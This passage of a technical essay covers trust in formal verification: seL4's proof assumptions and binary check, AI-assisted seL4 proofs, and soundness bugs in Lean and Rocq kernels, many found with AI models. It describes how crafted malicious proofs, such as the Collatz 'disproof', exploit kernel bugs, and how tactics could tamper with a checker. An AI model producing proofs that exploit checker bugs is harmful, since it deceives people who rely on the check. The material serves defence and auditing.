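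Œuf programs still pass through CompCert's unverified expansion and printing code, so the risks at the machine end remain. Œuf also accepts only certain built-in types, and programmers must rewrite recursive functions in a special form. CertiCoq leaves the same risks to whichever C compiler processes its output.

Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that generating code directly is safer than going through OCaml. A new code generator has to model instructions and calling conventions correctly, and far more people have tested OCaml's code generators by using them. But their evidence, like their argument about Coq's kernel bugs, depends on developers being honest. Honest developers are unlikely to implement an axiom with a counter and then rely on two calls returning the same value. An author trying to prove something false could do that, and the kernel would accept the proof. For code and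 proofs from such an author, the axioms and extraction settings need checking, even though they have caused no known bug in CompCert.

Œuf itself is built by extraction, because it includes CompCert, which contains unverified OCaml code. To compile CompCert with Œuf or CertiCoq instead, somebody would first have to rewrite that code in Rocq.

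## seL4: a written list of assumptions and a check on the binary

A compiler like CompCert preserves what a C program does, but the program may still be wrong. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved its C code correct, then checked the machine code that gcc, an ordinary compiler, produced from it. They also publish a list of what the proofs assume.

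seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs that run on top of it. This keeps it to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Programs hold capabilities, each of which gives the right to use a particular object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel.

According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the first proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The developers finished that first proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof.

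### From security properties to C

The proofs connect five descriptions of the kernel:

```
Security properties       which programs may affect or observe which others
Abstract specification    what each kernel operation does
Design specification      how it does so, with particular data structures
C code
Machine code
```

The developers proved that the abstract specification has the security properties. Refinement links the design specification to the abstract one, the C code to the design, and the machine code to the C code. A program refines a specification if everything the program can do is something the specification allows. Suppose that a kernel has to decide which thread, or running task, to run next:

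```
Abstract specification    choose any thread that is ready
Design specification      choose the first thread in the ready queue
C code                    next = queue_head;
```

If threads 1, 2 and 3 are ready and the queue is [2, 1, 3], the C code chooses thread 2. The abstract specification allows this, though it would also have allowed 1 or 3. To prove refinement in general, somebody defines when two states match. A queue matches a set of ready threads if it contains exactly those threads, and the C program's memory matches a queue if following the pointers from `queue_head` visits its members in order. The proof then has to establish this for every operation:

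```
If    abstract state A matches concrete state C,
and   the concrete program can go from C to C',
then  the abstract program can go from A to some A' that matches C'.
```

If an operation left a blocked thread in the queue, the resulting state would not match any abstract state the specification allows, and the proof would fail.

Refinement lets people reason about the specification instead of the code. For example, if the specification never runs a blocked thread, neither does the C program. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three security properties that carry over to the C program. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' use of resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation. All three depend on how people set the system up. Two programs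 are not isolated, for instance, if each has the right to write to the other's memory.

Proving that a kernel refines its specification does not by itself guarantee confidentiality. A kernel that chose the next thread according to one bit of a password would still satisfy a specification that allows any ready thread to run next, but other programs could learn the bit by observing which thread ran. Until 2026, seL4's information-flow proof required the kernel to follow one schedule, compiled into it, that gave each security domain a fixed amount of time. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since proved a version that can switch between several such schedules.

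### The seven assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, and recent releases have fixed bugs in code that some of them cover.

The first assumption is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. The ARM version has about 340 lines of it, and versions for other processors have a similar amount, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing hardware directly. If this code saved the wrong registers when the kernel switched threads, one thread could get another's data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports an error of this kind on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which lets seL4 run other operating systems as guests. The kernel did not switch a register called `PAR_EL1` properly, so one guest thread could overwrite the value another was about to read. The error also affected verified configurations, because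 the proof assumes that context switching works.

The hardware must also behave as the formal model predicts. A chip may have a design fault, a cosmic ray may change a bit in memory, or an attacker may use Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. Heiser notes that formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, but nothing guarantees that a given processor implements them correctly.

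The proof also assumes that the kernel manages caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) correctly, and that neither affects the kernel's own behaviour. A cache holds copies of recently used memory, and the TLB holds recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical ones. If the kernel withdrew a program's access to some memory but left the old translation in the TLB, the program could keep using that memory.

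seL4 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a critical bug in cache maintenance. On 32-bit Arm processors outside hypervisor mode, a program could ask for cache maintenance on a block of memory that was no longer mapped to any address. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had the bug, including the verified configurations. Proofs that rule out kernel crashes had existed for years and remained valid, because they relied on assumptions about the cache operations. To exploit the bug, an attacker needed capabilities that the common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to their components.

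The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and puts it into a consistent initial state. The proof covers only what happens afterwards, so if the boot code gave a program access to the kernel's memory, the theorems about the running kernel would rest on a false assumption. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but that proof is not part of the current chain of proofs.

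The proof fully covers how the kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs. But the kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation, while the model of the C code assumes that reads and writes always work normally. The developers worked out which conditions justify this assumption and proved that the kernel meets them. The foundation admits that "you have to trust us" here, because Isabelle cannot detect whether the developers missed a condition.

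Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel with incoming data. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, so their drivers need verification too. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs takes it into account.

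The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The foundation says that this is false. The model does not represent time. A program that handles a secret may leave traces in the cache, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not such timing channels. Sison (2026) cites earlier tests in which the x86 and Arm processors examined had no instruction to clear much of the state that programs leave in a core, and software could not close some of these channels at all. Sison and others are adding requirements for closing timing channels to seL4's proofs, but any such proof will depend on processors that provide a way to close them.

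### Checking gcc's output

The first seL4 proof stopped at the C code, so it also assumed that the compiler and the C parser, which translates C into Isabelle's logic, were correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed both assumptions by comparing the parser's output with the machine code. This method, called translation validation, covered the whole program and needed no help from the compiler.

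Their first step turns machine code into logic. Here is a function that averages two unsigned integers, with the instructions gcc produced and, in simplified form, the function that a tool called a decompiler extracted from them:

```
C              return (i + j) / 2;

Machine code   add r0, r1, r0       add r1 to r0
               lsr r0, r0, #1       shift r0 right by one bit
               bx  lr               return

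Decompiled     avg(x, y) = (x + y) >>> 1
```

The decompiler runs in HOL4 and proves a theorem for each function. For example, it proves that these instructions compute `avg` on a processor that obeys the ARM model. The model came from a Cambridge project whose researchers had tested it extensively against real processors. Compilers often store local variables in a region of memory called the stack, whereas the C model keeps them separate from memory. Sewell and colleagues therefore made the decompiler recognise stack accesses. This is fairly easy for seL4 because its C code never takes the address of a local variable.

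Next, both versions are converted to graphs in the same simple language. Each node updates a variable, tests a condition or calls a function, and the edges show which node follows. Isabelle proves that the C graph refines the parser's model of the C code. The decompiled functions are converted automatically, but there is no such proof for that step.

Two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then compare the graphs one function at a time. An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true, or reports that none exist. In the example, the solver searches for two 32-bit numbers for which the C graph and the machine-code graph return different results. If it reports that there are none, the functions match. Both versions return 0 when each input is 2,147,483,648, because the sum does not fit in 32 bits. This wrong average comes from the C code rather than the compiler, so the proof about the C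 code has to address it.

The C model also includes checks, such as one that a pointer is not null. The earlier proofs show that these checks never fail in seL4, so the solvers can assume they pass.

Loops are harder, because a solver can handle only a limited number of steps. If a loop runs four times, the tool uses the solver to confirm that a fifth round is impossible, and then treats the four rounds as ordinary code. For other loops, a search program looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that the two versions reach in step, with matching variables. A checker then uses the solvers to prove by induction that the two loops stay in step. The first promising candidate worked for 33 of the 43 loops, and the other ten took 15 attempts on average.

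Sewell and colleagues tested seL4 compiled with gcc 4.5.1 at two levels of optimisation:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not completed | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the 26 unfinished functions contained operations that the C proof also leaves out, or were initialisation code with nested loops. The check therefore covered everything in the original proof. The failures at level 2 occurred mostly because the search found no matching points in loops that gcc had rearranged, and they are not evidence of errors in gcc. Using level 1 made system calls 15 to 20% slower.

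The check found no compiler errors, but it found places where the C model and the compiler differed. The parser treated a type defined as a list of named constants as 32 bits long, while gcc uses the shortest type that fits. The developers changed seL4's source code to state the size. A verified compiler would not have solved this problem by itself, because it could be correct under an interpretation of C that differs from the C model's.

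### Two meanings of C

The developers had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert and found the result "unsatisfactory" for the same reason. CompCert's theorem relates machine code to a definition of C written in Rocq, while seL4's proofs use a different definition written in Isabelle/HOL. If the definitions differ on some statement in the kernel, both theorems are still true, but together they do not show that the machine code meets seL4's specification.

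Disagreement is most likely where a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard. For example, C lets a compiler assume that a program does not use the same memory for two incompatible types at once. An ordinary program gets fresh memory from a library function, but seL4 has its own operation that turns a block of free memory into an object such as a thread's record. The kernel has no way to signal this change of type to the compiler. To use CompCert's theorem, somebody would first have to show that all such code is well defined in CompCert's version of C.

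Proving the two definitions equivalent would also be difficult. The logics of Rocq and Isabelle/HOL are not directly compatible, and seL4's model translates each C program straight into functions in the logic, so the proof would have to be specific to seL4. Sewell and colleagues preferred to compare the machine code directly with the model that the seL4 proofs already used. gcc and the model then only have to agree on this one program, whether or not they follow the C standard.

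Their method adds to the trusted base. The foundation names Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, and the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, and concedes that the solvers do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle. If a solver wrongly reports a difference, the check merely fails, but if it wrongly reports no difference, a compiler error can get through. The trusted base also includes the unproved graph conversion, the program that builds the solvers' queries, and the loading of the machine code into memory. A bug in gcc would now do harm only if one of these trusted parts also failed in a way that hid it.

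### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

"seL4 is verified" is true only of certain configurations, meaning combinations of processor, board and optional features. The foundation's list, updated with later announcements from 2026, gives this picture:

| Configuration | C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
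| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, the latter in August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved in June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, except an optional fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

The mixed-criticality version lets urgent and less important tasks share a processor within strict time limits, as in a car. The machine-code entry for RISC-V comes from Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021). Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* confirms it, but the foundation's list omits it.

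Small differences between platforms can affect which proofs are available. Another 32-bit Arm board on the list, with floating-point support, has only the proof about the C code. All the proofs are for a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to systems that run a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

Unverified configurations have had more serious bugs. Version 16.0.0 fixed one on 64-bit x86 that let a malicious guest system run arbitrary code inside the kernel with help from the program managing it. The developers discovered several of the problems fixed in that release while working on new proofs for the mixed-criticality version.

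### Why the prover comes last on the list of worries

The foundation treats two further assumptions separately from the seven: that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. It considers an error in either very unlikely, partly because Isabelle has a small kernel and can export proofs to a separate checker. It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

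The record so far supports this advice. The foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of use and hundreds of tests for every change. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code in verified configurations. These are the project's own figures, and a "functional correctness defect" is a departure from the specification, so an unwise specification would not count. But if an Isabelle bug had hidden a serious error in the verified C code, that error would probably have shown up by now.

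The developers have started to search more systematically for errors in the parts that the proofs assume are correct. Version 16.0.0 focused on "validating assumptions", and for version 17.0.0 they audited unverified code in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in version 17.0.0.

### AI-written proofs for seL4

Few configurations have the full set of proofs, partly because the proofs take so much work, and several research groups are trying to automate it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. An earlier attempt on the same benchmark, FVEL, had proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8%.

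General language models struggled with these proofs. He et al. gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025, a theorem stating that swapping two capabilities does not create dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps. Both models misused `wp`, a proof command that seL4's developers wrote for reasoning about programs, and cited lemmas that do not exist. Neither found a correct proof, even with Isabelle's error messages.

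The new system uses much smaller models, some with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to suggest one proof step at a time. Isabelle tries each suggestion and returns the new proof state, which is what remains to be proved. If Isabelle rejects a step, a repair program keeps the useful parts, for instance by combining the lemmas with a different command. Other tools search for counterexamples so that the system doesn't waste time on false states. The system continues from the most promising state. If the search fails, the system calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's existing tool for finding proofs automatically.

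Training on proof states matters because an seL4 proof script is mostly a list of commands, with little to show why they work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) addresses the same problem by having a language model explain individual steps, given the proof state before and after each one, and using the explanations as training examples. *PROMISE* (2026) tests another proof generator on 223 theorems from seL4's proofs and counts a success only if Isabelle can replay the generated proof.

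In all this work, the language model doesn't have to be trusted, because Isabelle checks every proof. But nothing rechecks the solvers' answers in the comparison with gcc's output.

The benchmark is easier than verifying a new kernel, because seL4's developers had already written the specifications, stated the theorems and proved the supporting lemmas. Still, He and colleagues found that experts who worked with the system spent 71.1% less effort writing proofs, on average. Savings of that size could help extend the security proofs to configurations that lack them, such as 64-bit x86, but the assembly code, boot code and cache operations would also remain assumptions there until somebody specified and verified them.

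## Bugs in proof kernels and the value of several checkers

The seL4 Foundation ranks errors in Isabelle last among its worries, which is probably right for proofs written by honest people. But an AI system can search for errors in a prover much faster than people find them by accident. In 2026, several people used AI models to look for ways to prove False, from which every other statement follows.

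### A search through four checkers

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for soundness bugs in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. They found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda is a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself.

Seven bugs is a lot for Rocq, where people had previously reported a bug of this kind about once a year. But the counts can't be used to rank the four checkers, because human experts gave more help with some of them than with others. Finding nothing in Lean's official kernel was weak evidence that it had no bugs, and by the end of August people using AI had found several there.

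### Why two kernels should be safer than one

Lean can export a finished proof to a file, and any program that implements Lean's rules can then check it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent kernels protect against each other's bugs. If one accepts a proof and another rejects it, someone can examine the proof to find out which kernel is wrong. The slides of a June talk published by Lean (2026) list four kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn.

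The argument for using several checkers is good when errors are accidental. A programmer who writes a kernel from scratch in another language will probably make different mistakes, and the new kernel will run on a different runtime. Neither kernel has to be perfect, and nobody has to prove anything about either. A second kernel doesn't help with a badly stated theorem, though, because both kernels will correctly accept its proof.

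### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had developed CakeML's bootstrapping method, published a Lean proof, written with help from AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders for unfinished steps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

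De Moura explained in a postmortem that the "disproof" relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Skybrian quotes the postmortem at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Lean's bug was in its handling of inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. Definitions can be nested, as when each node of a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process a nested definition, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type, in this case a special version of the list type. Some types have parameters that do not appear in any of their values. The kernel left these parameters out of the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. Someone could supply an invalid expression there and use it to prove False.

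Lean's front end does check such expressions, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. The author had to use a Lean program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the error as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda checked the expression that Lean skipped, but it had a bug of its own. Some expressions take one component out of a structure, such as the first element of a pair, and include the name of the structure's type. The old version of nanoda did not verify that name. The "disproof" put a faulty expression of this kind in the place that Lean skipped, and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

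Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed, about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. In its release notes, the Lean Language Reference advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

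The two bugs came to light close together, and the reason is unclear. According to the postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, so several people found them at about the same time. The kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol supports Breitner's explanation, because the Lean Language Reference announced the fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar published the "disproof". The explanations are compatible, since a strong model could also have used a public bug report.

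De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This was true of the Collatz proof, which the latest nanoda would have rejected. Within a month, however, nanoda accepted a false proof that didn't need a second, unrelated bug.

### What the audit found

Lean's developers then audited the kernel. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and most of the others add checks as a precaution. Only two of the five bugs, one of them the Collatz bug, affected people who used Lean's recommended tool for suspicious proofs, and only if they did not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

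Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to look for bugs. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published on 21 August, credit Selsam with reporting one soundness bug and submitting an exploit for another. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for the bug Selsam reported. The same release fixed two problems in the software beneath the kernel. The table compares these bugs with the one behind the Collatz proof.

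| Problem in the official kernel or its runtime | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel did not check unused parameters in nested types (the Collatz bug) | The current nanoda was unaffected, but lean4lean had the same bug |
| The kernel's answer about whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both exploits, as did a new checker by Breitner |
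| The kernel could fail to recognise a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean is unaffected |
| A counter in the memory manager could overflow | Nanoda was unaffected because it does not use Lean's runtime |
| Old versions of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, could give wrong results | Kernels that do not use GMP would catch the errors |

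The bug in recognising propositions is the most troubling for anyone who relies on two kernels. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to stop people from extracting data from a proof. Suppose somebody proves "there is a number" twice, once using 0 and once using 1. If people could extract the number from each proof, 0 would equal 1, because the two proofs count as equal.

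The kernel therefore has to determine which expressions are propositions. It did this by simplifying an expression's type and checking the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the expression. Instead, it treated the expression as a non-proposition, so the ban on extracting data did not apply. The Nanoda checker was written by a different author in a different programming language, but it accepted the same false proof. Lean's developers also had to make the fix twice, because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the faulty code.

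The bug about equal expressions is subtler because no single result has to be wrong. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. It might find that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel kept groups of expressions it had found equal. Once a, b and c were in one group, the test would find that a equals c, though it would not have done so at the start. An attacker could make the kernel produce both results while processing one definition, creating an inconsistent rule that could be used to prove False.

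The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make that count overflow, and the runtime would then free memory still in use. The developers believed that somebody could use this to prove False. A second kernel written in Lean, such as lean4lean, uses the same runtime, so it offers no obvious protection against bugs in it.

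### Multiplying risks and adding costs

A small calculation shows why a second checker protects much better against accidents than against a search. Suppose that somebody submits ten million flawed proofs, and that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000:

```
Flawed proofs submitted                               10,000,000

The first checker accepts  1 in 10,000                     1,000

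Of those 1,000, the second checker accepts
    1 in 10,000, if the errors are independent               0.1
    1 in 100, if the errors are slightly related            10
```

If the errors are independent, the two error rates multiply, and probably none of the ten million proofs will get past both checkers. But if the second checker wrongly accepts even one in a hundred of the proofs that the first wrongly accepts, about ten will get past both.

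The calculation still assumes that flawed proofs are a random sample, which is not true of proofs by an author who searches for bugs. Suppose finding a usable bug takes 1,000 hours of computing for either checker, so finding one in each takes 2,000. Adding the second checker only doubles the computing time this author needs, whereas it made an undetected error 10,000 times less likely for an honest author.

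The author also has to combine the bugs into a single false proof that both checkers accept, because two separate proofs are useless if each checker rejects the one the other accepts. This may sometimes be impossible. In the Collatz case it was fairly easy, because Lean's bug left a place unchecked where the author could put anything, including an expression that nanoda would handle incorrectly. The proposition bug did not need to be combined with another.

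A third checker would make an attack harder, because the author would have to find another bug and meet another condition. How much harder depends on how different the third checker is from the other two.

### How different the checkers are

The four kernels named in the June slides come from only two independent designs. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean comes directly from the official C++ code and is "not really an independent implementation". That is why it had the Collatz bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as an experimental version of nanoda that represents variables differently.

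Checkers can share errors without sharing code, as happened when nanoda accepted the proposition exploit. A copy of a checker can also lack some of the original's bugs, and lean4lean apparently avoided this one.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for Lean checkers. In early 2026, it had five checkers, three of them complete, according to a discussion thread (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). By late November, it listed 36 entries, in languages including COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. Each checker receives 97 invalid proofs that it should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 tests have no expected result because either answer is acceptable. Checkers often disagree on these, so a disagreement between kernels does not always mean that one of them has a soundness bug.

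The best-known checkers do well:

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs not accepted | Processor time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | 0 | 2 (declined) | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 (rejected) | 40.3 minutes |

The fastest complete entry, nano-lean, checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 63 seconds, so even a very large body of proofs takes little time to check twice. Rejecting a valid proof inconveniences the proof's author but does not let a false statement through.

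Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof, with 29 such errors in total. That is an average of about 0.3 errors for each of the 97 tests, but six checkers accept the same invalid proof. Two of the six are versions of the same program and two others have related names, which leaves about four separate projects with the same error. That test involves nested inductive types, as do at least 16 of the 29 errors. People who write kernels separately seem to have trouble with the same difficult parts of Lean's logic.

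AI agents wrote one of the six, vow-lean-kernel, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Its description in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs. AI has made extra checkers easier to write, but if the same model writes several of them, or writes both the checker and the proofs, their errors may be related.

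Shared tests are still very useful because, once somebody finds a bug, a test for it lets the developers of every other checker see whether they have made the same mistake. But many of the invalid tests correspond to known bugs or pitfalls, so a perfect score is not good evidence that a checker has no unknown bugs. Similarly, on 27 July the only known way to make Lean's official kernel accept a false proof was the one Kumar had just published.

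### Moving rules out of the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz case in a July 2026 post on Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that somebody might find a terrible one tomorrow, but he questioned why Lean's kernel has to do so much.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and for calculating with recursive functions. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light instead construct these types and functions from simpler notions outside the kernel. When a user defines a tree type, for example, a program builds a suitable set and proves that it behaves as a tree type should. Because both provers follow the LCF design, a bug in that program can make the construction fail but can't create a false theorem. The same would have been true of a mistake in handling nested types like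 the one behind the Collatz case.

The Collatz bug and several of the August fixes were in code that Paulson's approach would keep out of the kernel, which makes his case stronger than a comparison of code sizes alone would.

The drawback is slow calculation, which CakeML's developers encountered in HOL4. Lean and Rocq can settle many questions by running a function inside the kernel, and their users write proofs that rely on this. Both systems also store complete proofs as data, and these would become much longer if they included every step of each calculation. Changing Lean's kernel in this way would therefore mean changing its logic and much of its library. Candle's verified method of fast calculation is a compromise for higher-order logic.

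A smaller kernel would not have prevented the errors in Lean's memory manager or in GMP. It also would not affect proofs that bypass the kernel's own calculations. For example, the proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used native evaluation to exploit a bug in how Lean cuts up strings.

### Proving a checker correct

Proving that a checker accepts only what the rules allow would rule out whole classes of bugs. In the Collatz case, anyone trying to prove this about Lean's kernel would have had to show that every part of an accepted definition is well formed, and the proof would have failed at the parameter the kernel never checked.

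For Lean, this work is unfinished. The lean4lean project consists of a working checker and an attempt to prove theorems about Lean's logic and that checker. According to the January 2026 talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, Lean's logic has an intended interpretation in ordinary set theory, but nobody had formalised the proof that the logic is sound. An older proof on paper does not apply directly to the current version of Lean, partly because Lean 4's kernel handles nested inductive types itself. Until the project's proofs are complete, lean4lean is mainly another unverified checker, and it shares much of the official kernel's design.

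Rocq has a more advanced project called MetaRocq, which *Touring the MetaCoq Project* describes under its earlier name. Its developers defined most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq, wrote a type checker for it, and proved that the checker follows the rules. They have to assume that calculations in the logic always end, because proving this would also prove Rocq's consistency, which cannot be proved inside Rocq. The verified checker also omits some features of the real kernel, such as its module system, so proofs that use those features still depend on the unverified kernel.

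MetaRocq's developers turn the checker into a runnable program by extraction, so it relies on the extractor and on OCaml's compiler and runtime. MetaRocq's theorem would not cover an overflow like the one in Lean's memory manager. Candle's theorem does cover its own memory manager, but Candle cannot read Lean or Rocq proofs.

Someone who receives a Lean proof from an AI system cannot yet run it through a fully verified checker. The best available substitute is to run the official kernel and at least one separately designed checker, such as nanoda, and to accept the proof only if every checker accepts it.

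### Keeping checkers up to date

An outdated checker offers much less protection against an author who searches for bugs than against an honest one. Once developers fix a bug, the report and the fix are usually public, and anyone can use them to attack people who have not updated. If one of two checkers is outdated, an attacker can use the known bug there and has to find a new one only in the other checker. Even if Kumar's model had not read the nanoda report, a later model could.

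Installing every update automatically carries a different risk, because an attacker who can alter the checker that people download does not need a soundness bug to get an invalid proof accepted. Users therefore need a way to confirm that their checker was built from the intended source code, such as comparing builds made independently on different computers.

Old proofs also need rechecking after a soundness fix, because the fix does not show whether someone had already exploited the bug. A proof that Lean accepted in June 2026 may fail in the current version. Anyone who kept the exported file can run it through the new checkers, and the time needed to check all of Mathlib suggests that doing this after every soundness fix is practical.

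## Checking a proof from an author who is not trusted

Even a bug-free kernel checks only the statement and proof that other software passes to it. In the DeepSeek case, Lean's front end never passed the proof on. The statement can also change before it reaches the kernel. Lean lets people define new notation, so an imported file could give a familiar symbol another meaning, and the theorem on the screen would then differ from the one the kernel checked. Rute mentions a simpler trick, putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem, which makes it true but worthless.

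How much checking a proof needs depends on its author. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system, such as code that turns on the debugging option that skips the kernel. A malicious attempt is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the user's computer. The reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. The DeepSeek case showed that this is sensible even when no deception is intended.

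### Check marks, axioms and stored proofs

The lightest check is a pair of blue check marks that the editor shows next to a theorem. They mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This catches missing steps, failed tactics and honest bugs in tactics. It assumes that the authors of the imported files were honest and made the same check themselves. The marks can therefore appear in a case like this:

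```
lemma_1       proof left unfinished
theorem_2     complete proof that uses lemma_1      ✓✓
```

Nobody has proved `lemma_1`, so nobody has really proved `theorem_2` either.

The command `#print axioms` exposes the problem. Lean turns every unfinished proof into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty type, and the third makes related objects equal, so that 1/2 and 2/4 can be the same fraction. Any other axiom is an assumption that somebody has to justify. Rute would accept one for an important earlier result that is too hard to prove in Lean, but warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

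The list of axioms is reliable only if whoever wrote the code was honest. Lean has low-level functions that can add a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel, and such a theorem doesn't appear in the list.

The tool lean4checker catches these unchecked theorems. When Lean builds a project, it stores the theorems and their proofs in compiled files, and lean4checker runs those proofs through the kernel again. This also catches accidental errors in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when Lean processes several proofs at once.

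lean4checker assumes that the compiled files are well formed, and an attacker could exploit this with a file that contains invalid pointers. The attacker may not even need such a file, because Lean tactics are programs that run when the project is built. A malicious proof could therefore tamper with the computer, including the checker, before the checker runs. lean4checker also accepts the stored statement as it is, so it can't detect that somebody changed the meaning of a symbol.

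### One proof through comparator

The Lean Language Reference now recommends a tool called comparator for every proof that may be malicious. An earlier version of the guidance reserved it for high-risk uses, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Lean's developers wrote comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

Suppose that somebody wants an AI system to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original. They write a challenge file with the definition of `reverse` and the theorem, leaving a placeholder where the proof should be. The AI system returns a solution file with the same definition and theorem, and a proof. A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms that the proof may use. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following, in slightly simplified form:

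```
1. Build      Compile the challenge in a sandbox.
2. Export     Write its definitions and theorems to a file
              in a simple format.
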